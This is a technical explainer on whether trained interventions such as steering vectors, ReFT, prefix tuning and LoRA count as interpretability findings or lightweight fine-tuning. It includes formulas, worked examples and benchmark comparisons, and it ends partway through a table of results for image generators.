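# Trained Interventions on Language Models: Interpretability or Lightweight Fine-Tuning?

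## What are these methods, and what is disputed about them?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Researchers can change its behaviour while leaving its weights fixed. They use gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, to fit a small extra object that acts on the model while it runs. The object may be a single vector, an edit to part of the network's internal state, a handful of artificial words or a compact correction to the weight matrices. Some of these techniques grew out of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and researchers still report the results as findings about the model. Others come from engineering, where they are called parameter-efficient fine-tuning and are used to adapt one large model to many tasks with little compute. The training is much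 the same in both cases, and researchers disagree about whether the methods differ in kind or only in size, and about what any of them can show about the model before the intervention.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3), and each layer computes a new vector for every token. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer, which many authors call an activation or a representation. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

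Each layer contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention moves information between tokens, so the hidden state at "it" can pick up information about the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP block works on each token's hidden state separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as taking its input from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adding its output back into that sum. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

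The additive design makes steering possible. When an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream at layer 15, later layers process it like any other content of the stream. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate of a hidden state therefore need not represent anything in particular, so interpretability researchers look for directions, meaning fixed patterns across all the coordinates.

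Weights are the numbers in the matrices that the blocks use to compute. They stay the same from one text to the next, while the network computes its hidden states afresh each time. Training sets the weights in small, repeated steps. Each step runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with new examples. An experimenter can also run the same procedure with every original weight locked. The calculation still passes back through the whole frozen model, but only the added object's numbers change.

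### The methods

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's hidden states to change what the model does. The kind that takes the least compute to make is the mean-difference vector, which is the average hidden state on texts that show some behaviour minus the average on texts that show its opposite. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) used multiple-choice questions that each appeared twice, once followed by the answer letter that fits the behaviour and once by the other letter. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor because the method needs no gradients.

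A trained steering vector is added to the model in the same way, but its values come from gradient descent on an objective, usually the probability of some desired text. Training can use very little data. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan trained each vector on a single example.

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains a small function that edits hidden states at chosen layers and token positions, so the edit can depend on what the hidden state already contains. Its main version, LoReFT, edits only a low-dimensional subspace of the hidden state, a few directions out of hundreds or thousands.

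Prefix tuning puts artificial tokens, which match no real words, in front of the text and trains the "key" and "value" vectors that every attention layer uses at those positions. A soft prompt is a lighter version that trains only the tokens' input vectors and lets the network compute everything in the later layers.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix and trains a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so there are few numbers to learn. After training, an engineer can add the correction to the weights, and the model then runs as fast as it did before. Broadly defined, an adapter is any small trained addition to a frozen model, so trained steering vectors, ReFT, prefix tuning and LoRA all count.

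Probes and interchange interventions are measurement tools. A probe is a classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. It does not affect the model's output. An interchange intervention replaces part of a hidden state with the value that part had when the model ran on a different text. Suppose the model is completing "The capital of France is", and the experimenter swaps in part of a hidden state from "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the swapped part encoded the country. The swapped-in values come from the model's own computation, though a later variant, distributed alignment search, uses training to choose which part to swap.

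### Two lineages

Interventions on hidden states began as experiments. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained many probes and catalogued what they could decode from networks, but this did not show whether or how the networks used that information. The natural next step was to change a hidden state and observe the output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers first showed in 2018 that a trained probe could steer a model. Even these experiments therefore used trained tools from early on.

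Parameter-efficient fine-tuning began as a way to save storage. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a full copy of the model for each task, and *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of one copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, as 350 gigabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take 35 terabytes, while one shared model with a hundred LoRA corrections needs about 354 gigabytes. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, also wanted to save storage and described their method as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning. They trained about 0.1 per cent as many parameters as the model contains and roughly matched full fine-tuning at turning data tables into prose, though not at summarising news. Researchers judged these methods by how well they scored and how few resources they used, and what the trained parameters represented was at most a side question.

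The lineages met in 2022 in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, by Subramani, Suresh and Peters. They froze a small version of GPT-2 and looked for a vector that would make it produce one particular sentence. Starting from random numbers, they used gradient descent to raise the probability of that sentence, with the loss function and optimiser that a fine-tuning run would use. When injected in the middle of the twelve-layer network, the vectors recovered their sentences perfectly or almost perfectly. The paper nonetheless describes them as extracted "without fine-tuning", on the hypothesis that the model already contained the information needed to produce the sentence.

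Subramani and colleagues recognized that the vector might simply store the sentence. They calculated that a sequence of 128 words takes about 896 bytes as plain text and the vector takes 1,536, so the vector is large enough to store it. They therefore repeated the search on random strings of tokens and recovered these less well than real sentences. This is good evidence that recovery depends partly on what the model learned about English, but the comparison doesn't show how much of a given sentence is stored in the vector and how much in the model.

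*ReFT* (2024) adapted an interpretability tool, the interchange intervention, for engineering. It replaces the value borrowed from another text with a learned value, trained to make the model give the right answers to a task. The method competes with LoRA on standard benchmarks while training 15 to 65 times fewer parameters.

Papers still describe trained steering vectors in different ways. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls gradient-trained steering vectors "fine-tuned" and uses theory developed for LoRA to choose their learning rates. Dunefsky and Cohan presented theirs at an interpretability workshop as a way of both interpreting and controlling models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses one set of vectors for both fine-tuning and interpretability. It trains a vector for each layer by reinforcement learning, a method that had earlier matched fully tuned models, and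 then examines the vectors to learn how training for reasoning changes a model's computation.

### A vector for politeness

Suppose an experimenter wants a curt chat model to answer politely. She collects a few hundred requests with polite replies, freezes the model, and adds a vector, initially all zeros, to the hidden states at a middle layer. She then uses gradient descent to adjust the vector so that the polite replies become more likely. After training, the model also responds politely to requests it wasn't trained on. If she removes the vector, the model becomes curt again. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) steer two open chat models towards politeness, using mean-difference vectors made from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts.

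A researcher might train a vector that makes a frozen model's replies polite. There is a fair case that she has found the model's politeness direction. The vector is the same for every request and contains no sentences, yet a question about a tax return gets a courteous reply about tax returns. Whatever turns this fixed list of numbers into suitable wording must therefore be in the frozen layers, which existed before she trained the vector.

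A researcher who trains a vector to make a model polite may have found how the model represents politeness, or she may have trained a very small polite model with the big network as its fixed part. The loss rewards any vector that makes the polite replies more probable, whether or not the model's hidden states move along that direction when it is polite without the vector. If she had trained a LoRA update on the same replies with the same optimiser, few people would say she had discovered the matrix the model uses for politeness.

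If the model already uses the direction, an engineer can monitor it during ordinary use and get some warning of a rude reply. If training the vector created the direction, monitoring it may reveal nothing useful, even if the vector steers the model well.

### Five claims about the polite model

Much of the disagreement arises because a working vector can seem to support claims of very different strength. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often present weak evidence as if it supported a stronger claim. Their example is refusal, where a chat model declines a request. Researchers may be able to predict refusal from a layer's hidden states even if that layer doesn't compute it, and they may cause refusal by editing those states without having changed *the* refusal mechanism. The politeness case can be separated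 into five claims in the same way.

The *presence claim* is that information about politeness can be decoded from the hidden states of the unmodified model. Researchers usually test this with a probe. The claim is false if the hidden states contain nothing that distinguishes polite exchanges from rude ones, and then no probe could do better than guessing on new text. One failed probe is some evidence against the claim but doesn't prove it false, because the probe may have been too simple to detect the information.

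The *use claim* is that the unmodified model relies on that information when it produces its output. Information can be present without being used. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that a probe can read but no later layer uses. The use claim is false if changing the information everywhere the model holds it would leave the replies exactly as polite as before. Erasing it in one place and seeing no change does not disprove the claim, because the model may keep a second copy.

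The *control claim*, which the experimenter tested directly, is that adding this vector makes the replies more polite. It fails if the vector does not make replies to new requests more polite, or if a random vector of the same length works as well. It also fails, on any sensible reading of "as intended", if the replies become polite only by ceasing to make sense. Panickssery and colleagues had to limit the strength of their vectors because large multiples degraded the text. The other four claims are about the original model rather than the modified one, and demonstrating control does not by itself establish any of them.

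Anyone who speaks of "the politeness direction" is making the *identity claim*, that the model represents politeness by that particular direction or subspace. The claim is false if the model, running without intervention, represents politeness along some other direction, or if it has no single direction for politeness, for example because it handles courteous openings and softened refusals by separate means. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards refusing may be only one of several structures involved in refusal. Venkatesh and Kurapath make the general point that a vector's success in shifting outputs as intended does not by itself show which internal direction is responsible for the trait.

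The last claim, the *latent-ability claim*, is that the model could already do the task and the intervention only brought the ability out. This is hardly in doubt for politeness in English, since most chat models become polite when asked. It is less clear for a model that has read almost no Korean, a language in which verb endings mark the level of courtesy. If the model produces the right endings after training on courteous Korean replies, it may have learned them from those replies, in which case the latent-ability claim is false.

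*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the same distinction for training in general, between making behaviours the model could already reach more likely and enlarging the set it can reach. The paper adds that the type of training does not determine which of these happens, since imitating good demonstrations can teach a model something new and reinforcement learning can merely amplify what was already there. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which formally defines teaching and eliciting, treats the distinction as essential for judging what a model is capable of. The question applies even to small trained objects, because the experimenter's vector has the capacity to store some information from the courteous replies, just as the vectors in the GPT-2 experiment could store a sentence.

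## Do steering vectors, ReFT, prefix tuning and LoRA perform the same operation?

For a single token, each of these methods is equivalent to adding some vector Δh to the hidden state h, because any change to h can be written that way. Someone who saw only one token's hidden state before and after could not tell which method had been used. The differences show up over many tokens, because the methods vary in how Δh depends on the input, which tokens receive it and where it enters the network.

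### Fixed vectors and weighted directions

A steering vector v gives every token the same Δh:

h → h + αv

Steering adds a vector αv to the residual stream, where the number α sets the strength. Doing this at every token is equivalent to changing a bias. A linear layer computes Mx + c from its input x, where M is a weight matrix and the bias c is a fixed vector. If the layer's output goes into the residual stream, adding αv to c has exactly the same effect as steering the stream at that point. (A network without biases would first need one added.) A bias acts on every token, so it can't reproduce a vector added only to the last token of the prompt.

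LoRA leaves c alone and changes M to M + BA, where A has only a few rows and B only a few columns. The output then changes by BAx. At rank one, the smallest size, B is a single column u and A is a single row a, so the change is

Δh = (a·x)u

where a·x is one number, the dot product of a with the input. A rank-one LoRA therefore pushes along a single fixed direction, as a steering vector does, but the input determines how far and which way. If a·x is 1 for one token and 5 for another, the second token gets a push five times as large. A LoRA of rank eight has eight such directions, each with its own weight.

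Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write these methods as cases of one formula:

(M + s₁ΔM)x + (c + s₂Δc)

The numbers s₁ and s₂ set the strength of the changes. A steering vector changes only the bias, LoRA makes a low-rank change to only the matrix, and unrestricted fine-tuning of the layer changes both. The algebra is correct, but it covers a single linear layer and cannot represent an edit that applies to only some tokens.

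Xu and colleagues then tested whether methods that share a formula also behave alike. They trained a vector, a LoRA and an unrestricted weight change at one layer of each of two chat models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and varied each intervention's strength. Each test prompt came with two matched answers, one expressing a target concept such as power-seeking and one expressing its opposite. They measured preference as the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. They measured utility as the log-odds that the model gives either of the two answers rather than anything else, a proxy for whether it is still doing the task.

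The curves had much the same shape for all three kinds of intervention. Preference first rose in proportion to the strength, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength and fell as the strength grew in either direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that utility falls because hidden states normally stay within a limited region, and later layers decode them less reliably the further an intervention pushes them out of it.

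Part of this similarity follows from the set-up. Raising the strength moves a token's hidden state along a straight line in all three cases (with LoRA, the line's direction varies by token), and almost any smooth response looks linear near its starting point. The similarities in the later levelling-off and loss of utility are more informative, because the formula doesn't require them. They suggest that the methods break the model in similar ways when the strength is too high, but they don't show whether the methods change the same things inside it.

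### Editing a subspace

Written out, the interchange intervention, from which ReFT took its form, is

h → h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

Here s is the hidden state from the run on the other text. The r rows of the matrix R are directions of length one, at right angles to each other. Rh gives the coordinates of h along those directions, and Rᵀ turns r coordinates back into a full-length vector. The formula replaces h's coordinates in this subspace with those of s and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If R covers every direction, the result is s, and there is nothing to learn. Researchers call this case whole-state patching.

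LoReFT keeps the formula and replaces the borrowed coordinates Rs with Wh + b, which the method calculates from h itself:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Gradient descent sets R, the matrix W and the r numbers in b.

Particular values of W and b give several simpler interventions. If W equals R, the terms Wh and Rh cancel and leave h + Rᵀb, which is a steering vector. If W and b are both zero, the formula becomes h − RᵀRh, which removes the component of h along the chosen directions. If W is zero but b is not, every hidden state gets the same coordinates along those directions.

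An example with two-dimensional hidden states shows the differences. Let R = (1, 0), so that only the first coordinate can change, and let s = (7, 4). For h = (2, 1) and a steering vector with b = 3, the bracket is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, and the result is (5, 1). The table gives the other cases and adds a second hidden state for comparison.

| Setting | New first coordinate | (2, 1) becomes | (−4, 2) becomes |
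|---|---|---|---|
| W = R, b = 3 (steering vector) | old value plus 3 | (5, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| W = 0, b = 0 (erasure) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| W = 0, b = 3 (fixed value) | 3 | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
| W = (0, 1), b = 3 (general LoReFT) | second coordinate plus 3 | (4, 1) | (5, 2) |
| Rs in place of Wh + b (interchange) | 7 | (7, 1) | (7, 2) |

The steering vector keeps the two hidden states six units apart in the first coordinate, while erasure and interchange remove that difference. No single steering vector could reproduce the interchange on both inputs, because the interchange adds 5 to the first coordinate of one and 11 to that of the other. If the first coordinate represented politeness, a steering vector would make a polite reply and a rude one more polite by the same amount, whereas the interchange would make them equally polite.

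*ReFT* also includes a cheaper version called DiReFT, which drops the subtraction and the requirement that the directions be at right angles:

h → h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

*ReFT* compares DiReFT, which computes h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), to LoRA applied directly to hidden states. DiReFT allows exactly the same edits as LoReFT at the same rank, although its formula looks less constrained. LoReFT multiplies out to h + Rᵀ(W − R)h + Rᵀb, and because training can make W any matrix, W − R can be any matrix too. Conversely, any W₂ can be rewritten using orthonormal rows, with the leftover factor moved into W₁ and b. In the experiments, however, DiReFT consistently scored slightly worse than LoReFT.

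Two methods that can make the same edits may still learn different ones, because how a method parameterizes its edit affects each gradient step. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about methods that change weights. It classifies 382 methods and treats which changes a method can make separately from how it trains.

The comparison between DiReFT and LoRA is limited because LoRA modifies a weight matrix and, as *ReFT* notes, the residual stream has none. A block's output matrix receives only what that block has just computed, while the hidden state in the stream also contains what earlier layers added. An edit that reads the stream can therefore respond to information that never passes through that matrix.

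### What a prefix does to attention

Prefix tuning doesn't fit the formulas above, because it works through the weighted averages that attention computes. Each attention head scores a token's query vector against the key vector of every available token. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to get that token's weight. The head's output is the average of the tokens' value vectors, using those weights. A prefix adds a few trained keys and values to those of the tokens.

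Let T be the sum of the exponentials over the real tokens and P the sum over the prefix tokens. The weights now have T + P in the denominator where they had T before. Collecting the real tokens' share and the prefix's share gives a result that He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*:

h → (1 − λ)h + λz, with λ = P / (T + P)

In this formula, h is the head's output without the prefix, z is the weighted average of the trained values, and λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. With a single prefix token, z is a fixed vector. The formula can be rewritten as h + λ(z − h), so the prefix moves the output part of the way towards z, whereas a steering vector moves it by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. The size of the prefix's effect also depends on the token and its context, since both influence λ.

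With more prefix tokens, z becomes a blend whose proportions depend on the query. He and colleagues use this to connect prefix tuning to bottleneck adapters, small trained networks that compress a vector to a few numbers, apply a nonlinear function and expand the result again. A prefix does much the same, compressing the vector to one number per prefix token, and LoRA does it without the nonlinear function. They also note that a prefix calculates its change from the attention block's input, whereas a typical bottleneck adapter uses the block's output. A prefix can change only attention, while a bottleneck adapter can also be placed after an MLP block.

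The mixture formula implies that a prefix can never change which of two real tokens gets more attention, because it shrinks both shares by the same factor, 1 − λ. Suppose the exponentials for two real tokens are 6 and 2, so that they receive 75 and 25 per cent of the attention. Adding a prefix token with an exponential of 8 takes half of the total and leaves them with 37.5 and 12.5 per cent. The first real token still gets three times as much as the second.

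Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, conclude from this that prefix tuning is strictly less powerful than full fine-tuning, even when both train the same number of parameters. They took a one-layer, one-head transformer trained to sort digits into ascending order and tried to teach it to sort them into descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85 per cent accuracy, and prefix tuning scored zero. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not make it start with the largest. Full fine-tuning can reverse that order because it can change the matrices that produce queries and keys.

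The limit applies within one layer. A prefix in layer 1 changes the hidden states that layer 2 receives, which can alter which tokens attend to which in layer 2. Fine-tuning still has more freedom there, because it can change the rule that combines two tokens' hidden states into an attention score. A prefix leaves that rule unchanged apart from scaling, and adds only terms that each depend on one of the two tokens.

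Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) then proved what looks like the opposite in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. A single attention head with suitable frozen matrices can approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any precision, if the prefix is long enough. Each prefix token acts as a sample point. Its key marks a place on the sphere, and its value stores the function's output there. An input near that place gives the token a high attention score, so the head's output is close to the stored value.

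The construction obeys the mixture formula. Its frozen matrices make the scores among real tokens so low that almost all attention goes to the prefix, which makes λ close to 1, and the order among the real tokens no longer matters. For functions of a whole text, the construction needs two more attention layers than the text has tokens. Two layers compress the text into a single number, and the others compute one output each. The specially chosen frozen weights thus have to combine the tokens, which a prefix can't learn to do within a layer.

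The 2023 limit holds for every frozen network, whereas the 2024 theorem shows only that a suitable one exists. Petrov and colleagues think it highly unlikely that training on real data would produce the network needed for whole texts. The prefix length that guarantees the result is also far too long for practical use. In the smallest case covered, an eight-dimensional sphere, the bound on length grows as the 378th power of one over the permitted error. They don't know whether this bound is tight, so the length actually needed may be much shorter. They suggest that real prefixes change how the network processes single tokens, and that attention patterns from pretraining move information between tokens. The theorem is therefore a good argument against the claim that a frozen model must limit what a prefix can do, but it is weak evidence about what prefixes do to models in use.

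*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to think that prompts cannot do everything weight changes can. It treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a range of possible tasks and uses the prompt as evidence about which one it faces. The prompt can make a task in that range more likely but cannot add a new one, so on this account some tasks are out of reach of even the best prompt and require a change to the weights. The argument applies most directly to prompts made of real words. Trained prefix vectors need not resemble anything in the training data, so it is less clear that the model uses them as evidence.

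Prefix tuning also differs from the other methods in that it generally has no setting that leaves the model unchanged. Attention weights are computed with an exponential, which is never zero, so the prefix always takes some attention. A steering vector of zeros, a LoRA with B = 0 and a LoReFT with W = R and b = 0 all change nothing, so training can start from the unmodified model and move away from it gradually. Li and colleagues accordingly classify LoRA as a path through weight space that begins at the frozen model, and prefix tuning as an extension of the network that does not start from that point.

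### Editing hidden states compared with changing weights

The formulas so far describe what happens at one place. It is harder to tell whether an edit to hidden states can imitate a change to the weights once the rest of the layer has acted on it. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studies this for the MLP block. The paper uses "steering" to mean trained edits that may depend on h, as ReFT's do, so its results cover more than fixed vectors.

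An MLP block turns the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, called features, and a matrix W_d turns the features back into a vector for the residual stream. Suppose an experimenter slightly changes the hidden state just before the block. The features change slightly, and W_d passes the change on. Fine-tuning the matrices that compute the features has an effect of the same form. When Adila and colleagues keep only the terms proportional to the size of the change, which is what "first-order" means, the two expressions match except for one term that only fine-tuning has:

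(ΔW_d)m

Here m is the list of features and ΔW_d is the change to the output matrix. Fine-tuning can use the existing features in a new way, but an edit made before the block cannot do so directly. An edit made after the block can supply the missing term because it adds to the output.

The match between weight changes and hidden-state edits is looser than strict equivalence. In most current models, two separate matrices compute the features together, so a single edit to the hidden state would have to reproduce the changes to both matrices for every input. The first-order analysis shows that the effects have the same form, but it does not guarantee that every weight change has a matching edit. Adila and colleagues also say the link is local and may fail when the changes are large.

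They recommend editing after the block's output has joined the residual stream. In the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output made up only 40 to 70 per cent of the size of the hidden state there, so an edit to that output alone would miss the rest. In principle, adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original hidden states for each input would copy any fine-tuned model. This is true by definition, so it doesn't show whether a simple edit can come close. In their experiments, a low-rank linear edit at every layer came near to full fine-tuning in accuracy.

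Adila and colleagues also prove that the two approaches express different functions. In their simplified layer, the MLP adds F(x) to the residual stream's input x, so the output is x + F(x). Fine-tuning the MLP's output matrix can rescale F(x) without changing x. A linear edit after the block applies to the whole sum, so it can't change F(x) separately from x.

Suppose that x is a single number and F is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The original layer, x + F(x), gives 4 for x = 2 and −2 for x = −2. Fine-tuning can switch the MLP off, which changes the outputs to 2 and −2. The edit can't produce these outputs because it must multiply 4 and −2 by the same factor. It can, however, multiply both by zero, which fine-tuning the output matrix can't match because F(x) is already zero at x = −2 and the output stays at −2. In a real hidden state with thousands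 of dimensions, x and F(x) often lie in different directions, so an edit can treat them separately to some extent. The proposition rules out an exact match between the methods but doesn't establish how often the difference matters.

Training can also make different operations look alike. When Adila and colleagues trained a weight change and a hidden-state edit together, both at first learned much the same directions. They attribute this to the gradients early in training, when the weight change follows the correlation between the model's errors and the features, and the edit follows the correlation between the errors and the hidden states. In the Llama layers they examined, the main output directions of the two nearly coincided. They had to force the two changes into perpendicular subspaces to get much benefit from using both.

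Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, go in the opposite direction and convert a trained LoRA into steering vectors. They multiply the LoRA by a strength s and calculate how fast the hidden state at some layer changes as s increases from zero. This rate of change is a vector that differs between inputs, so they average it over a set of examples and use the average as the steering vector. The average is the fixed vector with the smallest total squared distance to the vectors for those examples.

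The conversion introduces two errors, and Kunda and colleagues give a bound for each. First, the hidden state may not change in proportion to s, because the layers in between are nonlinear. This error is at most proportional to s² times the largest second derivative along the way, which measures how sharply the response curves. Second, averaging introduces error because a fixed vector can't vary with the input. The bound on this error grows with the distance between the examples' hidden states and with how quickly the rate of change varies from one to the next.

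The rank-one LoRA from earlier shows the loss from averaging. It changes the layer's output by s(a·x)u, which is exactly proportional to s, so there is no error from curvature at that output. If a·x is 1 for half of the examples and 5 for the other half, the steering vector is 3u, which overshoots by 2u on the first half and undershoots by 2u on the second. If a·x were 3 for one half and −3 for the other, the steering vector would be zero, even though the LoRA changes the output for every example.

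These bounds describe the relation between LoRA and steering vectors more precisely than the claim that both are weight updates. A LoRA is close to a steering vector when its effect is nearly the same for all relevant inputs and nearly proportional to its strength. Whether these conditions hold depends on the particular LoRA and set of texts, so the answer can differ between two adapters of the same size. The bounds are worst-case, and the actual error may be much smaller. Kunda and colleagues also developed a way of combining LoRAs that is designed to keep both errors low, and the resulting combinations convert to vectors more accurately. Trainers can therefore make adapters easy to convert, but this doesn't show that ordinary LoRAs are essentially steering vectors.

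### Differences of size and differences of form

The methods train very different numbers of parameters. The counts below are for one layer or one square weight matrix, with hidden states of 4,096 coordinates.

| Method | Calculation | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 2 × 4 × 4,096 + 4 | 32,772 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 2 × 8 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Prefix of ten tokens | 2 × 10 × 4,096 | 81,920 |
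| Full weight matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |

The prefix count above is for separately trained keys and values, as He and colleagues describe them. Petrov and colleagues define a prefix as one trained vector per position and layer, which passes through the frozen key and value matrices. This halves the count to 40,960 per layer. A soft prompt of ten tokens also takes 40,960 numbers, but for the whole network.

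Much of the spread in the table comes from settings that an engineer can choose. LoReFT at rank 8 would train 65,544 parameters, eight more than the LoRA in the table. Since the two methods train nearly the same number of parameters at each place when their ranks are equal, the large reductions reported for LoReFT must come from using lower ranks and fewer places. The difference between LoRA and retraining a whole matrix is also one of size, because raising the rank lets LoRA make more of the possible changes to the matrix, until at full rank it can make all of them.

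Longer prefixes are more expressive, but Li and Liang found that scores peaked at about 10 tokens for turning tables into text and about 200 for summarising, then fell slightly. The number of trained values is therefore a poor predictor of how a method will perform in practice.

Steering vectors differ in form from general LoReFT, LoRA and prefixes because their Δh doesn't depend on the input. Making a fixed vector larger doesn't turn it into a LoRA, and adding a hundred steering vectors at the same place is equivalent to adding a single vector, their sum. This difference describes Δh only where the intervention is applied, since later frozen layers can still turn a constant Δh into effects that vary with the input.

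The methods also differ in which tokens they act on. LoRA normally acts on every token, including those that the model generates. *ReFT* edits the hidden states of a fixed number of tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* uses prompt-only steering vectors, which are not applied to generated tokens. These vectors work mainly by changing the keys and values that the model stores for the prompt and uses when generating each new token. They therefore resemble a prefix more than an ordinary steering vector, even though the formula is still h + αv, but a prefix adds new keys and values instead of changing existing ones.

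The effect also depends on where a method intervenes. A LoRA on an MLP block's output matrix can use only that block's features. An edit to the residual stream acts on those features and on everything earlier layers added, so the two methods can produce different functions unless the rank is high enough to rewrite the layer completely. A prefix acts inside attention and can only pull each head's output towards the prefix's trained values.

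These differences do not follow the division between interpretability and engineering. The two most similar formulas are those of the interchange intervention, which is an interpretability experiment, and LoReFT, which is a fine-tuning method. Both edit the same kind of subspace in the same way, and they differ only in where the new coordinates come from. Prefix tuning is much less similar to either of them.

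## How much of what fine-tuning achieves can a fixed vector achieve?

The algebra shows which of these methods can vary their effect with the input, but not how often a task requires this. To find out, researchers train the methods on the same task and compare their scores.

### Supervised tasks

In 2024 *ReFT* reported that learned edits to hidden states could rival LoRA with 15 to 65 times fewer parameters. On eight tests of common sense, its LoReFT method brought Meta's LLaMA-7B to an average of 80.2 per cent, against 74.7 for LoRA. LoRA did better on four sets of arithmetic problems, averaging 46.9 per cent against 42.6 for LoReFT. The arithmetic tasks required the model to write out its working, and LoReFT edits hidden states only at the prompt's tokens, so its influence probably weakens as the answer gets longer. The LoRA scores came from earlier papers, so the two methods were not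 tuned in the same way.

Adila and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks and four models with one to eight billion parameters, and LoRA did much better than ReFT. Depending on the model, LoRA's average score ranged from 2.2 points below full fine-tuning to 0.8 points above it, while ReFT's was 2.8 to 10.9 points below. However, they applied ReFT at every layer, whereas its inventors chose the layers by search. Adila and colleagues' own adapter came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04 per cent of the parameters.

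That adapter makes a rank-eight edit at every layer that depends on the hidden state, so its result doesn't show what a fixed vector can achieve. Adila and colleagues also trained a version with only a fixed vector at each layer. It averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, with 0.001 to 0.003 per cent of the parameters.

Individual results vary a lot around the average. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed vectors matched full fine-tuning on yes-or-no reading questions and on a test of what pronouns refer to. On Qwen 3 4B, they scored 65.3 on ListOps, compared with 77.1 for full fine-tuning and 74.0 for the rank-eight adapter. ListOps requires the model to evaluate nested operations, such as the maximum of a list that contains the minimum of another list. A rank-one adapter, which responds to the input, did no better than the fixed vectors on that task, although it had a higher average on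 three of the four models.

Adila and colleagues report how far their results are from full fine-tuning, but not how much they improve on the untrained model. A vector that scores three points below full fine-tuning may have achieved most of the gain from fine-tuning or hardly any of it, depending on the untrained model's score.

### Reinforcement learning in image generators

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much of fine-tuning's gain a fixed vector could achieve. They studied diffusion transformers, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps to make a picture. At each step the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the noisy picture should change.

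Engineers often improve an image generator with reinforcement learning. The model draws several pictures for a prompt, a program called the reward scores them, and training makes pictures like the higher-scoring ones more likely. One reward checks whether the picture contains the text specified in the prompt. Another, GenEval, checks whether the right objects appear in the right arrangement, and several others predict which pictures people will prefer.

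Meral and colleagues took six image models and two video models that other teams had tuned in this way, some with a LoRA and some by changing all the weights. For each one, they froze the untuned generator, added vectors to the outputs of its blocks, and adjusted the vectors until its velocity predictions came close to the tuned model's. The objective did not include the reward, although for one of the base models they used the reward on separate prompts to choose how long to train.

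The vectors are fixed in that the choice of vector never depends on the prompt, the token or the starting noise. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) has 188 of them, four for each of 47 block outputs. The generator runs every step twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the results. At each block output, each run has one vector for the early steps and another for the late steps. Each vector has 1,536 numbers, for a total of 288,768, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA trained with reinforcement learning.

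The table gives the percentage of the reinforcement-learning gain that the frozen generator recovered, first with vectors made by averaging and then with fitted ones.

| Base model | Reward | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0 | 90.8 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore, no penalty for drifting from the base model | 70.8 | 95.2 |
| SD3.5-M | Requested text | 21.5 | 94.4 |
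| SD3.5-M | Objects and arrangement (GenEval) | 12.2 | 95.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 64.7 | 90.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0 | 96.3 |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Human preference (HPSv3) | 59.3 | 111.9 |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Rule-based puzzle score | 60.8 | 89.8 |

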